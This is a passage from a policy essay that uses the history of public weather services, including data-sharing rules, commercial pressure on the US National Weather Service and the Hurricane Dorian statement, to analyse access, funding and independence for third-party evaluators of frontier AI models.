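The developer can also change the conditions during a test, sometimes unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have switched to a weaker version of a model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Updates have invalidated earlier results, and limits on the number of questions have been "crushingly low". A weather service would have a similar problem if someone kept moving its thermometers without telling it.

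Developers also have a lot of influence over what the public learns. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors, so readers cannot judge how good the assessments were. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful to METR, but outsiders cannot check it.

ECMWF's old distinction between forecast data and maps made from it would help decide what an evaluator should be free to publish. Nobody can rebuild a model from its test score, just as nobody can recover a forecast's data from a wind map. But a competitor could train its own model on thousands of complete answers. A developer therefore has a decent commercial reason to restrict full transcripts but a weak one to restrict scores.

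### Proposals for secure access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what could go wrong at each level of access. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published it with support from Google. The paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies and evaluators.

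The paper rates the ability to change a model's internal workings as the most dangerous kind of access, because a malicious evaluator could remove safeguards or insert a hidden fault. Even asking the model questions carries some risk, since the answers could help someone copy it. The proposed protections include sealed computing environments that data cannot leave, security checks on evaluators' staff, and passwords that expire automatically. Contracts would require evaluators to tell the developer within a set number of hours if they find dangerous abilities in a model. Evaluators acting in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits.

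These measures would remove much of the security reason for refusing access, but developers would still decide who gets it. The paper makes developers alone responsible for the technical controls against every risk it lists. It also proposes that evaluators have a duty to report dangerous abilities to the developer. A government that relied on outside evaluators would want those reports too.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for access, and decisions were still ad hoc. Definitions of the access levels also vary. Hurel and colleagues use the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but put a model's raw reasoning at the grey-box level, while Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box access. A developer that promised "AL1 access" but withheld the raw reasoning could therefore keep its promise under one definition and break it under the other.

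### Who ran the models

Parties other than developers also control access to data and models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controlled the resources in twelve African AI evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. It distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and access to models.

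Three researchers coded each project from public documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. The projects fell into three groups:

- In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design. For a study of ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied the images, while a team in Barcelona trained the system and did the analysis.
- In five, Africans led the design but lacked infrastructure of their own. The Masakhane research community, for example, translated two sets of test questions into six African languages for its Uhura benchmark. It then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several of the co-authors worked for OpenAI.
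- In three, Africans led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, which a foundation grant paid for.

Only Sunbird and a South African project on the sentiment of tweets reached a high level of independence. Projects that controlled only the design never got beyond a partial level. Adan and colleagues define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, which weakens this result because, as they admit, it builds some of the link between control and independence into the definitions. They also treat a foundation grant as fully under the evaluator's control but a company's free credits as only partly under it. That is reasonable while the grant lasts, but a foundation can also decline to renew it.

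Sunbird trained the models it tested, and the South African team adapted existing ones, so neither needed a developer's permission to test a secret product. Both also used little computing power. Some kinds of evaluation can therefore be done independently at fairly low cost. No project had access to an unreleased or internal version of a company's model, and money alone would not have been enough to get it.

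None of the programmes that gave the African projects credits or grants offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Researchers had to apply again for each project or when their credits ran out. The commercial programmes did not make public their rules on what researchers may publish. A group whose work embarrasses a provider may reasonably wonder whether its next application will succeed, even if nobody has threatened it.

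The study also covers three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The table shows the number of tests in which each member ran models.

| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or helped to lead | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
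| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role in the design grew. In February 2025 it checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports, but there is no record of Kenya having the right to rerun the tasks it wrote.

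Canada is rich and did not run models either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may leave out some of what they did. Secrecy does not explain it either, at least in the first two exercises, because the language tests used models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download. The institutes that led the work still ran most of the tests, probably because they had the software and computers ready.

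Adan and colleagues also link control to scoring errors. In July 2025 the AI systems that graded the answers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member of the network, and Kenya had no control over the graders. Kenyan staff with such control would plausibly have found the Kiswahili problem earlier. But helping to lead a test does not guarantee a good grader. Japan helped to lead the February test, and the automated grader did worst in Japanese, where it disagreed with people 18.9% of the time.

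The study's main recommendation is that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using what they helped build. The lead institutes would lose some time and central control, but several network members could then repeat a disputed result.

### What an "essential" class of AI information would contain

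The WMO treats data as core if countries need them to protect life and property. An equivalent test for AI would treat information as core if outsiders need it to find out whether a model could cause serious harm, or to protect themselves if it could. No government or institute appears to have adopted a list of core information for AI. The list below is a suggestion, based largely on the types of information that Charnock and colleagues describe.

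| Class | Contents | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential, public | Which version evaluators tested, for how long and with what access; the methods and main results; a list of safeguards; warnings of serious dangers | Everyone, with a delay if the developer must first repair a fault |
| Essential, restricted | Access before release, including to a version that does not refuse requests; the model's raw reasoning; its instructions and tools; internal test results; notice of any change during the test | Evaluators who meet security standards |
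| Additional | Further training of the model; access to its internal workings; details of the training data; the exact settings of safety filters | Evaluators who need it for a particular test, under conditions the developer may set |

Resolution 40 offers no good precedent for the restricted class, because it gave essential data to every member without conditions. Unlike temperature readings, a model without safeguards could help someone attack a city, so the rules on who qualifies would matter as much as the list. If developers wrote those rules, they could exclude their harshest critics and still claim to share everything essential.

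A fair objection is that the additional class contains what an evaluator needs for a confident verdict on the most dangerous models. One answer is to move items into the essential class as a model's abilities grow, so that a developer with a model far ahead of the rest would have to allow white-box tests. A government could write the principle into law and put the list of items in regulations, as the WMO did in 2021. The list would need frequent changes, since new kinds of model may need new kinds of test.

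"Without charge" would also need a different meaning, because every answer from a large model uses computing power. If developers could charge evaluators for the cost of delivery, a well-funded institute could easily pay, but a group like Masakhane might not be able to afford to test the model at all. Somebody would have to pay for a basic amount of computing.

### Who could compel its release

Resolution 40 was an agreement among governments that mostly covered data they already held. AI safety institutes could fairly easily make a similar agreement about their own results, methods and warnings, but they could not promise one another access to models that belong to companies.

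The WMO's system also relies on countries needing each other's data. The 2021 policy states that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained". A country that withholds its observations risks losing its neighbours' data, whereas an AI developer that refuses an evaluator access to its model loses very little, because it can test the model itself. Developers do have reason to tell their rivals about attacks that get past safeguards, since an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's. Voluntary exchange seems most likely to last for this kind of information.

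Someone must have the power to require access to the models themselves. The AI Act gives the European Commission that power, but it does not give METR or Kenya's institute a right to test models on its own initiative. The EU's code of practice goes somewhat further by committing the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not define "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues propose their three levels of access partly to supply a definition.

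The American and British institutes cannot require developers to give them access to models. Their governments could make access a condition of selling to the state. This would need no general law on AI, but it would only reach companies that want public contracts. A British law requiring access before a model goes on sale in Britain would give its institute more leverage. A developer could respond to such a law by not selling in the country, though it would lose far more by leaving a market the size of the EU than by leaving Kenya. Governments can also obstruct access, as when the United States asked that new models be kept from Britain's institute.

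## Whether commercial providers can narrow what the public body does

Even when a public body has all the data it needs, private firms may persuade a government to stop it from giving its results to the public so that the firms can sell them instead. American forecasting companies have pressed for this since at least the 1990s, and some of their complaints are reasonable.

### The firms' case

Barry Lee Myers, then chief executive of the Pennsylvania forecasting company AccuWeather, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2014 that competing with the weather service in the company's early decades had been like competing with a Post Office that carried every parcel for free. A firm in that position can charge only for what makes its product better than the free one, and the state can shrink that difference by improving its own product.

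One company told the National Research Council that this had happened with ultraviolet radiation. In 1994 the company made an agreement with an eye-care company to create an index of the danger to skin and eyes, when the government had none. The weather service then hurried out its own. According to the service, though, the Environmental Protection Agency had approached it about an index early in 1993, because skin cancers and cataract operations were increasing. So the service probably did not copy the idea, but the company still had to sell something that the government was giving away.

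Another complaint, about free forecasts for the next 14 days, quoted AccuWeather's founder, Joel Myers, who asked whether the government would go on to forecast 28 days and expect companies to sell the 29th. The weather service replied that it knew of no principle that let it withhold forecasts taxpayers had already paid for.

The firms also object to taxpayers paying for forecasts that businesses use. "If they need special weather information, why do they get it for free?" Barry Myers asked about utility companies in Nextgov's *Santorum*. This is a good argument against free tailored forecasts, since taxpayers pay for something that benefits a power company's shareholders. It is much weaker against ordinary forecasts, which the state has to make anyway to warn of storms. It can be hard to establish which kind a customer is getting. One firm said it had failed to win Idaho Power as a client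 because the government's office in Boise gave the utility a tailored forecast every morning. The weather service answered that the utility used standard products available to anyone.

The market for private forecasts has survived alongside free government ones. In the same testimony, reported by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Myers estimated that private companies delivered 95% of the weather information reaching businesses, the media and the public. The estimate comes from the industry itself, and much of the information presumably began as government data. Myers credited the industry's growth to the weather service's 1991 promise not to compete with it. The promise may have helped, but the web spread in the same years and gave every forecaster a cheap way to reach customers.

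### The clause of 1991

Under the 1991 policy, the service would not compete "when a service is currently provided or can be provided by commercial enterprises", except for services that the law required.

During the public consultation, one commenter suggested limiting the ban to areas where private services "are available". The National Weather Service (1993) kept the wording "can be provided" when it put the policy into its operations manual, but in its reply it also promised to continue services that the private sector did not offer. If several firms could have sold a frost forecast for cranberry growers but none did, the ban would have required the Weather Service to stop issuing one, even though it had promised to continue.

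The 1991 wording was also broader than that of a similar 1978 clause. The National Research Council notes that the earlier clause covered only "specialized services for business or industry". Some firms concluded from the new wording that the service could no longer give the general public anything a company might supply. The service thought the meaning had not changed. It would refuse to tailor a forecast for a ski resort or a sports team but would go on forecasting for the public.

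"Can be provided" is a poor test, mostly for reasons the National Academies set out in their chapter of recommendations. Private firms can do much of what a weather service properly does. They also decline work they could do, because other projects pay better, so the public could lose a service without any firm replacing it. And the clause would cover more work each time technology improved, so the state would have had to give up more each decade even if nobody had decided that it should. Advanced weather modelling, for example, once needed a government computing centre, but by 2003 it could run on a desktop computer.

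The firms' reading also had a legal problem, because acts of Congress outrank an agency's policy and the act of 1890 requires the service to forecast the weather and distribute the information. The National Research Council concluded that the policy clause could not oblige the service to stop whenever a business wished to take over. Pielke adds that the policy had no procedure for settling disputes and no penalties.

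The promise still seems to have affected what the service did. Its ultraviolet index covered 58 cities when it began in 1994. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American Cancer Society and members of Congress, among others, asked the service to cover 160. The service refused after a meeting that included private forecasters. It also decided not to put a contour map of the index on its website, and gave firms the data to cover the rest of the country. People in the other 102 cities had to rely on a newspaper, a broadcaster or a company's website for warnings about skin cancer risk. The service did not say that commercial objections were the reason, but they are the most likely explanation.

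The manual also barred staff from giving the daily forecast on radio or television, because that would affect competition among private media. They could still go on air when severe weather threatened.

### The cuts of 1995 and 1996

The services that Congress and the Clinton administration ended in the mid-1990s were a clearer loss. The National Weather Service's *Agriculture, Fire Weather Service and Marine Radiofax Privatization Questions and Answers* explained the changes to customers, some of whom were angry.

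| Service | Ended | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for farmers, such as haying, lettuce-ice and cranberry-bog forecasts | 1 April 1996, with some frost forecasts continuing to 20 April | Private firms, for growers who would pay |
| Forecasts for state and local agencies planning controlled burns and other work apart from wildfires | 1 October 1995 | Private firms; some states built their own service |
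| Radio transmission of weather charts to ships | 1 October 1995 | The US Coast Guard |
| National Weather Summary | 1 October 1995 | Private firms |

The government saved $3.3 million a year and cut 45 posts, 37 of them in farm and frost forecasting. Part of the saving only moved a cost to another agency. The weather service still drew the charts, but the Coast Guard paid to transmit them because it decided that its ships needed them.

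Small family farms were the largest group of customers for the agricultural forecasts. One question came from an orchard owner who could not afford a private meteorologist. The service acknowledged that many of those affected were in this position and suggested that growers buy a forecast together. It had a directory of more than 330 weather companies but could not guarantee that any would serve a particular area. Some growers had helped pay for a government radio transmitter so they could hear farm forecasts, and they wanted their money back.

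The cuts also put some shared data at risk. The government had reassigned the meteorologists who forecast frost and took seasonal readings by hand. The National Weather Service (1996) told Congress that it was working with growers to keep the readings going. Private forecasters needed the readings too, so a cut meant to make room for business could have damaged the data those forecasters used.

In practice, withdrawing the money was enough to cut agricultural forecasts, even though federal regulations listed them among the basic services of local weather offices. A 1992 law also restricted any reduction in service when the weather service closed an office. One customer complained that the cuts broke an earlier assurance that service would not get worse in parts of Washington, Oregon and California. The weather service replied that the assurance covered only its warnings and forecasts, and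 that the law did not apply to services it could no longer afford.

Private firms' share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Budget resolutions had proposed these transfers in 13 of the previous 15 years, and both the White House and Congress wanted to balance the budget. They agreed in 1995 that the private industry, with about $200 million in annual revenue, had become large enough to take over the services. The industry's existence therefore helped justify the transfers, but the documents do not show any company lobbying for these particular cuts. The National Weather Service (1995) promised that the transfers would not endanger the general public. Its summary for Congress the following April did not report how many growers had found a private forecaster.

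By contrast, the service stopped making forecasts for particular events. Under its 1993 manual, staff could support a golf tournament if severe weather might threaten a large crowd, and they could help with the Olympics. In June 1996 the head of the service prohibited event-specific forecasts in a memo, and the prohibition became a formal rule in 2000. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, private meteorologists forecast for each venue, while the government handled storm warnings, aviation and security. According to the National Research Council, everyone thought this arrangement worked well.

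Forecasting thunderstorms for festivals is a matter of public safety as well as a commercial opportunity. The National Weather Service (2008) cited the danger to spectators as background when it proposed to update its policy on events and clarify what private forecasters should do. In later guidance, it told staff to direct organisers to its standard warnings and forecasts, which might meet some of their needs.

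### The attempts to change the law

The Commercial Weather Services Association, which had about 30 companies and independent meteorologists as members, tried in the late 1990s to get the 1991 language into the weather service's governing law. The service objected, although it had chosen the words "can be provided" itself, and the campaign failed. Presumably it objected because a law would have let companies ask a judge what the words meant, whereas the service could interpret its own promise for itself.

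In December 2004 the service's parent agency, NOAA, replaced the 1991 policy with one that contained no such promise. Four months later Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania introduced the *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005*. Its key clause would have stopped the government from providing any weather product or service that "is or could be provided by the private sector". There were three exceptions:

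- severe-weather forecasts and warnings to protect life and property
- services that the Commerce Secretary found private firms unwilling or unable to provide
- services that the United States owed under international aviation agreements

The second exception would have fixed one fault of the 1991 clause by letting the government do work that no firm wanted. But the bill defined a "product or service" to include any system that senses or communicates weather data. Read literally, this definition might have stopped the government from running a weather satellite that a company was willing to run, although another clause made the weather service responsible for collecting data. The bill would also have repealed the 1890 list of duties.

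Supporters and critics disagreed about what the bill would do to the service's website. AccuWeather wanted the 1991 policy back, but Myers told Nextgov that the company had "no objection whatsoever" to government information on the internet. Santorum's spokeswoman said that the bill did not specifically address the website. Masters (2005), in *Update on the National Weather Service Duties Act of 2005*, read the bill literally and warned that ordinary government forecasts might soon be illegal. That fear was reasonable, because the bill's requirement that the service release its forecasts to everyone at the same time would have been little use if another clause stopped it from making them.

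Pilots were among the strongest opponents. The pilots' association AOPA, in its brief *National Weather Service Duties Act of 2005*, described the bill as an apparent effort by commercial vendors to remove a competitor. Its president told ABC News (*Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access*, 2005) that taxpayers would have to pay twice. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida, where four hurricanes had struck the year before, wrote to President Bush opposing the bill.

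Two days before Santorum introduced the bill, Joel Myers gave $2,000 to the senator's political action committee. The two Myers brothers had given more than $11,000 to Santorum and the Republican Party since 2003, according to Fox News' *Storm Brews Over Santorum PAC's Weather Dealings*. Santorum and Barry Myers both denied any connection between the donations and the bill, and Santorum said he had worked on the issue for three years. The donations are documented, but the claim that they bought the bill is conjecture. Pennsylvania had at least 14 commercial weather companies, which gave its senator an ordinary political reason to help them.

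In *AccuWeather president calls for regulation of US National Weather Service*, Joel Myers made the fairer complaint that the service gave some institutions its data early, which could help them trade in weather derivatives (contracts that pay out according to the weather). The bill's requirement to release everything simultaneously would have ended this early access, and Congress could have passed it without the ban on competition.

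The bill died in committee. It had no cosponsors in the weeks after its introduction, and Legilist, which tracks legislation, lists no action after 21 April 2005, when the Senate ordered a reprint.

### A nomination, a blueprint and a court ruling

In October 2017 President Trump nominated Barry Myers to run NOAA. Powerboat World's *Trump’s pick to lead Weather Agency spent 30 years fighting it* recounts that one of the Myers brothers had once visited Senator Santorum's office to complain about the government giving away its forecasts, though Santorum could not remember which brother it was. A NOAA administrator can change the agency's policy on private firms without asking Congress, so Myers might have been able to restore the clause that the bill had failed to bring back. The full Senate never voted on his nomination, and he withdrew in November 2019 for health reasons.

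Project 2025, a set of policy proposals from the conservative Heritage Foundation, went further than AccuWeather had by proposing that the weather service fully commercialise its forecasting. It argued that companies could perform some of NOAA's functions more cheaply and to a higher standard (Ma and Wong, *A meteorological arms race is shaping up about privatizing the weather*). AccuWeather's chief executive, Steven Smith, responded in 2024 that the company had never suggested full commercialisation and did not agree with it. This position fits the company's interests, because AccuWeather builds on government observations and models and would have to pay for them if a private owner took over. Private forecasters have good reason to want the government to keep the costly early stages of forecasting and leave them the profitable later ones.

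The act of 1890 is still in force in 2026, and the weather service still provides its forecasts free. The service lost several hundred staff in 2025, when the second Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Those cuts also affected many agencies that have no commercial rivals, so the service's losses are poor evidence of pressure from forecasting companies.

In Germany, a company got a court to restrict the state's weather service. The service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, launched a free app without advertising in 2015 that gave ordinary forecasts as well as warnings. WetterOnline, a private company whose own app earned money from advertising, sued. A regional court in Bonn ruled for the company, and in December 2017 the state service began charging about two euros for the full app while keeping the warnings free. In the final ruling, in March 2020, the Federal Court of Justice held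 that the service could give away warnings but not a full weather app. The service's governing act generally required it to charge for its work and exempted only certain services, such as warnings. The court treated this requirement as a rule of fair competition, which a competitor could enforce.

The German court asked what parliament had exempted from charges, not whether a firm could provide the forecasts. The first question is much easier for a judge to answer, and parliament could change the answer by amending the act.

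### Which routes have worked

| Route | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Trade association's campaign, late 1990s | Failed |
| Statute | Santorum's bill, 2005 | Died in committee |
| Budget | Farm, fire and other services, 1995–96 | Services ended or moved elsewhere |
| Agency policy | Non-competition clause, 1991 | Lasted until 2004 |
| Agency policy | Ban on event forecasts, 1996 | Took effect; the service later revised its rules |
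| Agency's own restraint | Ultraviolet index, 1999 | Stayed at 58 cities |
| Appointment | Myers at NOAA, 2017–19 | Never confirmed |
| Court | German weather app, 2020 | The company won |

Both attempts to write a general ban into American law failed, while several narrower restrictions took effect. This is probably because a general ban alarms pilots, sailors and senators from hurricane states together, whereas few people would defend a forecast for cranberry bogs and most voters never learn that it has ended. Eight cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and the list probably undercounts restrictions made out of public view. A failed bill leaves a public record, but there may be no record when an official drops a planned service after a phone call from a company.

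Where companies succeeded, other forces also contributed. Politicians who wanted to save money supported the budget cuts, and the German court was applying an existing law. Companies seem to do best when they ask for something a government already has another reason to do.

### The same pressures in AI evaluation

AccuWeather already had customers and wanted the government to withdraw from part of the market, whereas AI evaluators mostly want the government to be more involved. Some AI assurance work also has customers already, because companies want to know whether a product is reliable. But Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations of the gravest risks depend on political support, through rules that use them or through grants and state contracts. Evaluators of these risks therefore have an interest in persuading governments to create a market for their work.

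The best-documented case is California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, helped draft the bill while he was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. He later gave up his stake in the company, but Leicht thinks the conflict of interest had arguably already reduced political support a good deal. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

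Other evaluators, including two auditing firms and staff of METR and Apollo Research, have openly supported rules that could bring them work. Their arguments may still be right. People who test models for a living are likely to know why testing matters, but they are also likely to overestimate how much testing the world should pay for.

More broadly, Leicht charges that many prominent evaluators share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect seeking work for their sister organisations. Leicht presents this as a political weakness that opponents will exploit, but does not show that it has changed any evaluator's findings or any law.

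The essay's remedy is to make evaluators more strictly commercial and less mission-driven, while public institutes and civil society decide which evaluations to order. This would separate those who run the tests from those who require them. The history of weather forecasting gives some reason to doubt that it would keep evaluators out of politics. AccuWeather was a commercial company, and its executives spent years trying to change what the government did. Requiring evaluators to disclose their lobbying and their funders would probably help more than changing their legal form, though it would not remove their interest in influencing policy.

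Suppliers have also urged governments to buy more. Scale AI's blog post *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026) calls outside evaluators the "backbone" of a new American system in which they would build the tests, run them and deliver the findings. Government agencies would choose the dangers to examine, supply experts and interpret the results, and developers would provide access to their models. Scale wanted the government to start commissioning evaluations at once, and thought this needed no new law or agency.

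The post discloses the company's existing partnership with the government's testing centre, which has divided the work in much the same way since February 2025. Its claim that Washington has no standing, independent capability to evaluate models is less fair to the centre, which had agreements with five leading developers by that month. Read charitably, the claim means that a body with at most $10 million a year could not do the job fast enough. But a government that agreed could give the centre more staff, whereas Scale's plan would spend the money on outside evaluators.

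Scale did not ask anyone to stop the centre from running its own tests, and there is no evidence that the post changed government policy. The chemistry questions that the company published with the centre in October came from a partnership already more than a year old. It is so far a conjecture that suppliers will leave the centre with nothing to do except sign contracts.

No AI testing body appears to work under a non-competition clause either. If a government adopted the 1991 wording, it would do a lot of damage. Companies sell software for testing AI models, so Britain's AI Security Institute would have to stop giving away Inspect, its own testing software, even though METR and Apollo Research both rely on it. A company could also provide almost any unclassified test.

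The American centre would also be easier to restrict than the weather service was, because as of June 2026 it had no equivalent of the act of 1890, which conflicted with the companies' interpretation of the 1991 policy. A department that wanted to leave a type of testing to private firms could tell the centre to stop doing it.

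## Whether assessors can stay independent of those who pay or command them

Private auditors may lose clients for reporting faults, and government scientists may lose their jobs. The six companies in the White House accord will choose their own external auditors and presumably pay them. CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, has no clients, but the White House has directed its officials more closely since April.

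### Why repeat business softens findings

When a company pays for its own audit, it picks the auditor, agrees a fee and decides each year whether to renew the contract. This can affect the findings even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each yearly audit of an AI developer, and a satisfied client renews nine times out of ten. The auditor can expect nine more audits from that client (*r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the renewal rate). If a critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal to one in two, and later renewals stay at nine in ten, the expected number falls to 0.5 × (1 + 9), or five. The critical report therefore costs the auditor the profit on four audits, which is $800,000.

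The threat of punishment pushes auditors toward honesty. If a supervisor re-examines one audit in ten and always recognises a false report, the fine must exceed $8 million to make honesty more profitable than lying. If the supervisor re-examines half of all audits, the fine must exceed only $1.6 million. If somebody other than the client assigns the auditor, a critical report costs the auditor nothing, so a small fine is enough.

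Few auditors would consciously make this calculation, but Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a paying client may be unconscious. An auditor who has watched a company's staff fix ten problems may sincerely give them the benefit of the doubt on the eleventh. The problem is worse in a small market. An accountant with two hundred clients can lose one without much harm, but an auditor who could work only for the six companies in the White House accord would lose a sixth of the market with each client lost. Insurers and large customers put some value on a reputation for strictness because they want reports they can trust, but they do not choose the auditor.

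### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to break this link comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions for the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and compared them with the rest over two years. They made four changes:

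- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the repeats.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

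The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Plants probably cut emissions because the board could punish them for breaking the limit, which made an honest report a threat. An honest report under the White House accord poses no such threat, because a company can ignore it without penalty.

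The experiment shows convincingly that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them, but it cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the same plants received all of them together. This makes the result harder to apply to AI, where some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Repeating the readings would be the hardest. A second technician can put the same kind of probe in the same chimney, but a second team of AI evaluators might need weeks, and its results could differ because it is better than the first team at getting a model to do things. Random assignment would be difficult because there are few assessors to choose from. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of advanced AI, with 21 to 50 people at METR and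 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The groups also specialise in different risks. Apollo mostly looks for deception and SecureBio assesses biological risks, so a lottery for a biological audit might have very few entrants.

A central fund that pays auditors a fixed fee could work without hundreds of companies or auditors. Even with only three qualified auditors, someone other than the developer could choose which one examines the developer and pay that auditor. But there are too few AI developers for a repeat of the Gujarat experiment among them to reveal much.

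### Who else could pay

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies currently fund AI evaluators. In an appendix on "auditee pays", Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives and suggest that these could be combined. The drawbacks in the table are mostly inferences from who would hold the money.

| Who pays | Why the payer might want the truth | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to care about losses they do not cover |
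| A fund run by a regulator | The regulator needs accurate findings to do its job | The auditor depends on the government instead |
| Businesses that use AI in high-risk or regulated work | They suffer when a product fails | They care mainly about their own use, and each would like the others to pay |
| A levy on the industry, run by an industry body | One company cannot stop the payments | The companies may share an interest in gentle audits |
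| A levy run by an independent body | No company controls the money | Somebody has to appoint the body |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they profit from measuring risk accurately. That argument is good for ordinary failures, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's records, but weaker for disasters. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay an auditor to tell the two apart. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all.

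A levy looks better for the gravest risks. The amount would hardly be an obstacle, since moderately thorough audits of six companies might cost as little as $6 million. Deciding who administers the levy is harder. Brundage and colleagues call for research rather than recommending a payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### What evaluators accept from developers

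METR has gone further than most assessors by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free computing credits and access to their models. Credits give a company less influence than a fee would, because METR cannot pay salaries or rent with them. If one company withdrew its credits and model access, METR would survive but could no longer test that company's models before release.

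Brundage and colleagues identify evaluators' dependence on developers for access as a source of pressure, even when no fee is involved. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so an evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one. Funding audits through a levy would not reduce this pressure unless the body that assigns the auditors could also guarantee them access.

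Contracts may also restrict what an evaluator publishes. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website was subject to this condition. METR was right to disclose this, since readers could take it into account, but they still could not tell whether an earlier draft had been harsher.

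A developer can fairly ask to correct mistakes and protect trade secrets, but neither requires a veto over the report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to point out factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A contract could give the developer ten days to object and let the auditor decide what to change, with any remaining objections printed beside the report. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for the auditor who asks least, disclosure of financial ties, and a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. The cooling-off period would worsen the shortage of auditors, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that makes one.

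### A rebuke to the forecasters

Publicly funded assessors don't depend on a paying client, but they still answer to superiors in government. The clearest weather case began on 1 September 2019, when President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that Hurricane Dorian would "most likely" hit harder than expected. The weather service's Birmingham office, which was getting questions from worried residents, tweeted that Alabama would see no impacts. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet.

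On 5 September the acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, whose department includes the weather service and its parent agency, NOAA. Mulvaney wanted a correction, an explanation or both. Officials drafted a statement at Commerce headquarters the next day, with Ross and his chief of staff joining by telephone. NOAA then issued it unsigned. The statement criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the best available forecasts.

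The criticism was technically accurate but misleading. A map from the morning of the tweet showed a 5–10% chance of tropical-storm-force winds in a small part of Alabama. The Birmingham office normally waits for a 30–40% chance before issuing a watch, the milder kind of alert, and 50–60% before issuing a warning. The map was also computer-generated, without human adjustment, and showed the same chance for Cuba, which the storm could have reached only by turning due south. The forecasters knew that Alabama's probability was falling, and they gave the public a conclusion that people could not have drawn from the map alone.

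Neil Jacobs, the acting head of NOAA, and Julie Roberts, its communications director, told investigators that they had objected to the sentence about Birmingham. Roberts remembered hearing that the statement "wouldn't meet the need" without it. Commerce officials remembered no objection. It is hard to know who was right because the official who typed the drafts on a tablet kept none of the earlier versions.

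The investigators found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs or others. Jacobs agreed that nobody had made such a threat, but said he "definitely felt like our jobs were on the line". A rule against threatening scientists would therefore have done little good here.

### What the inquiries could and could not do

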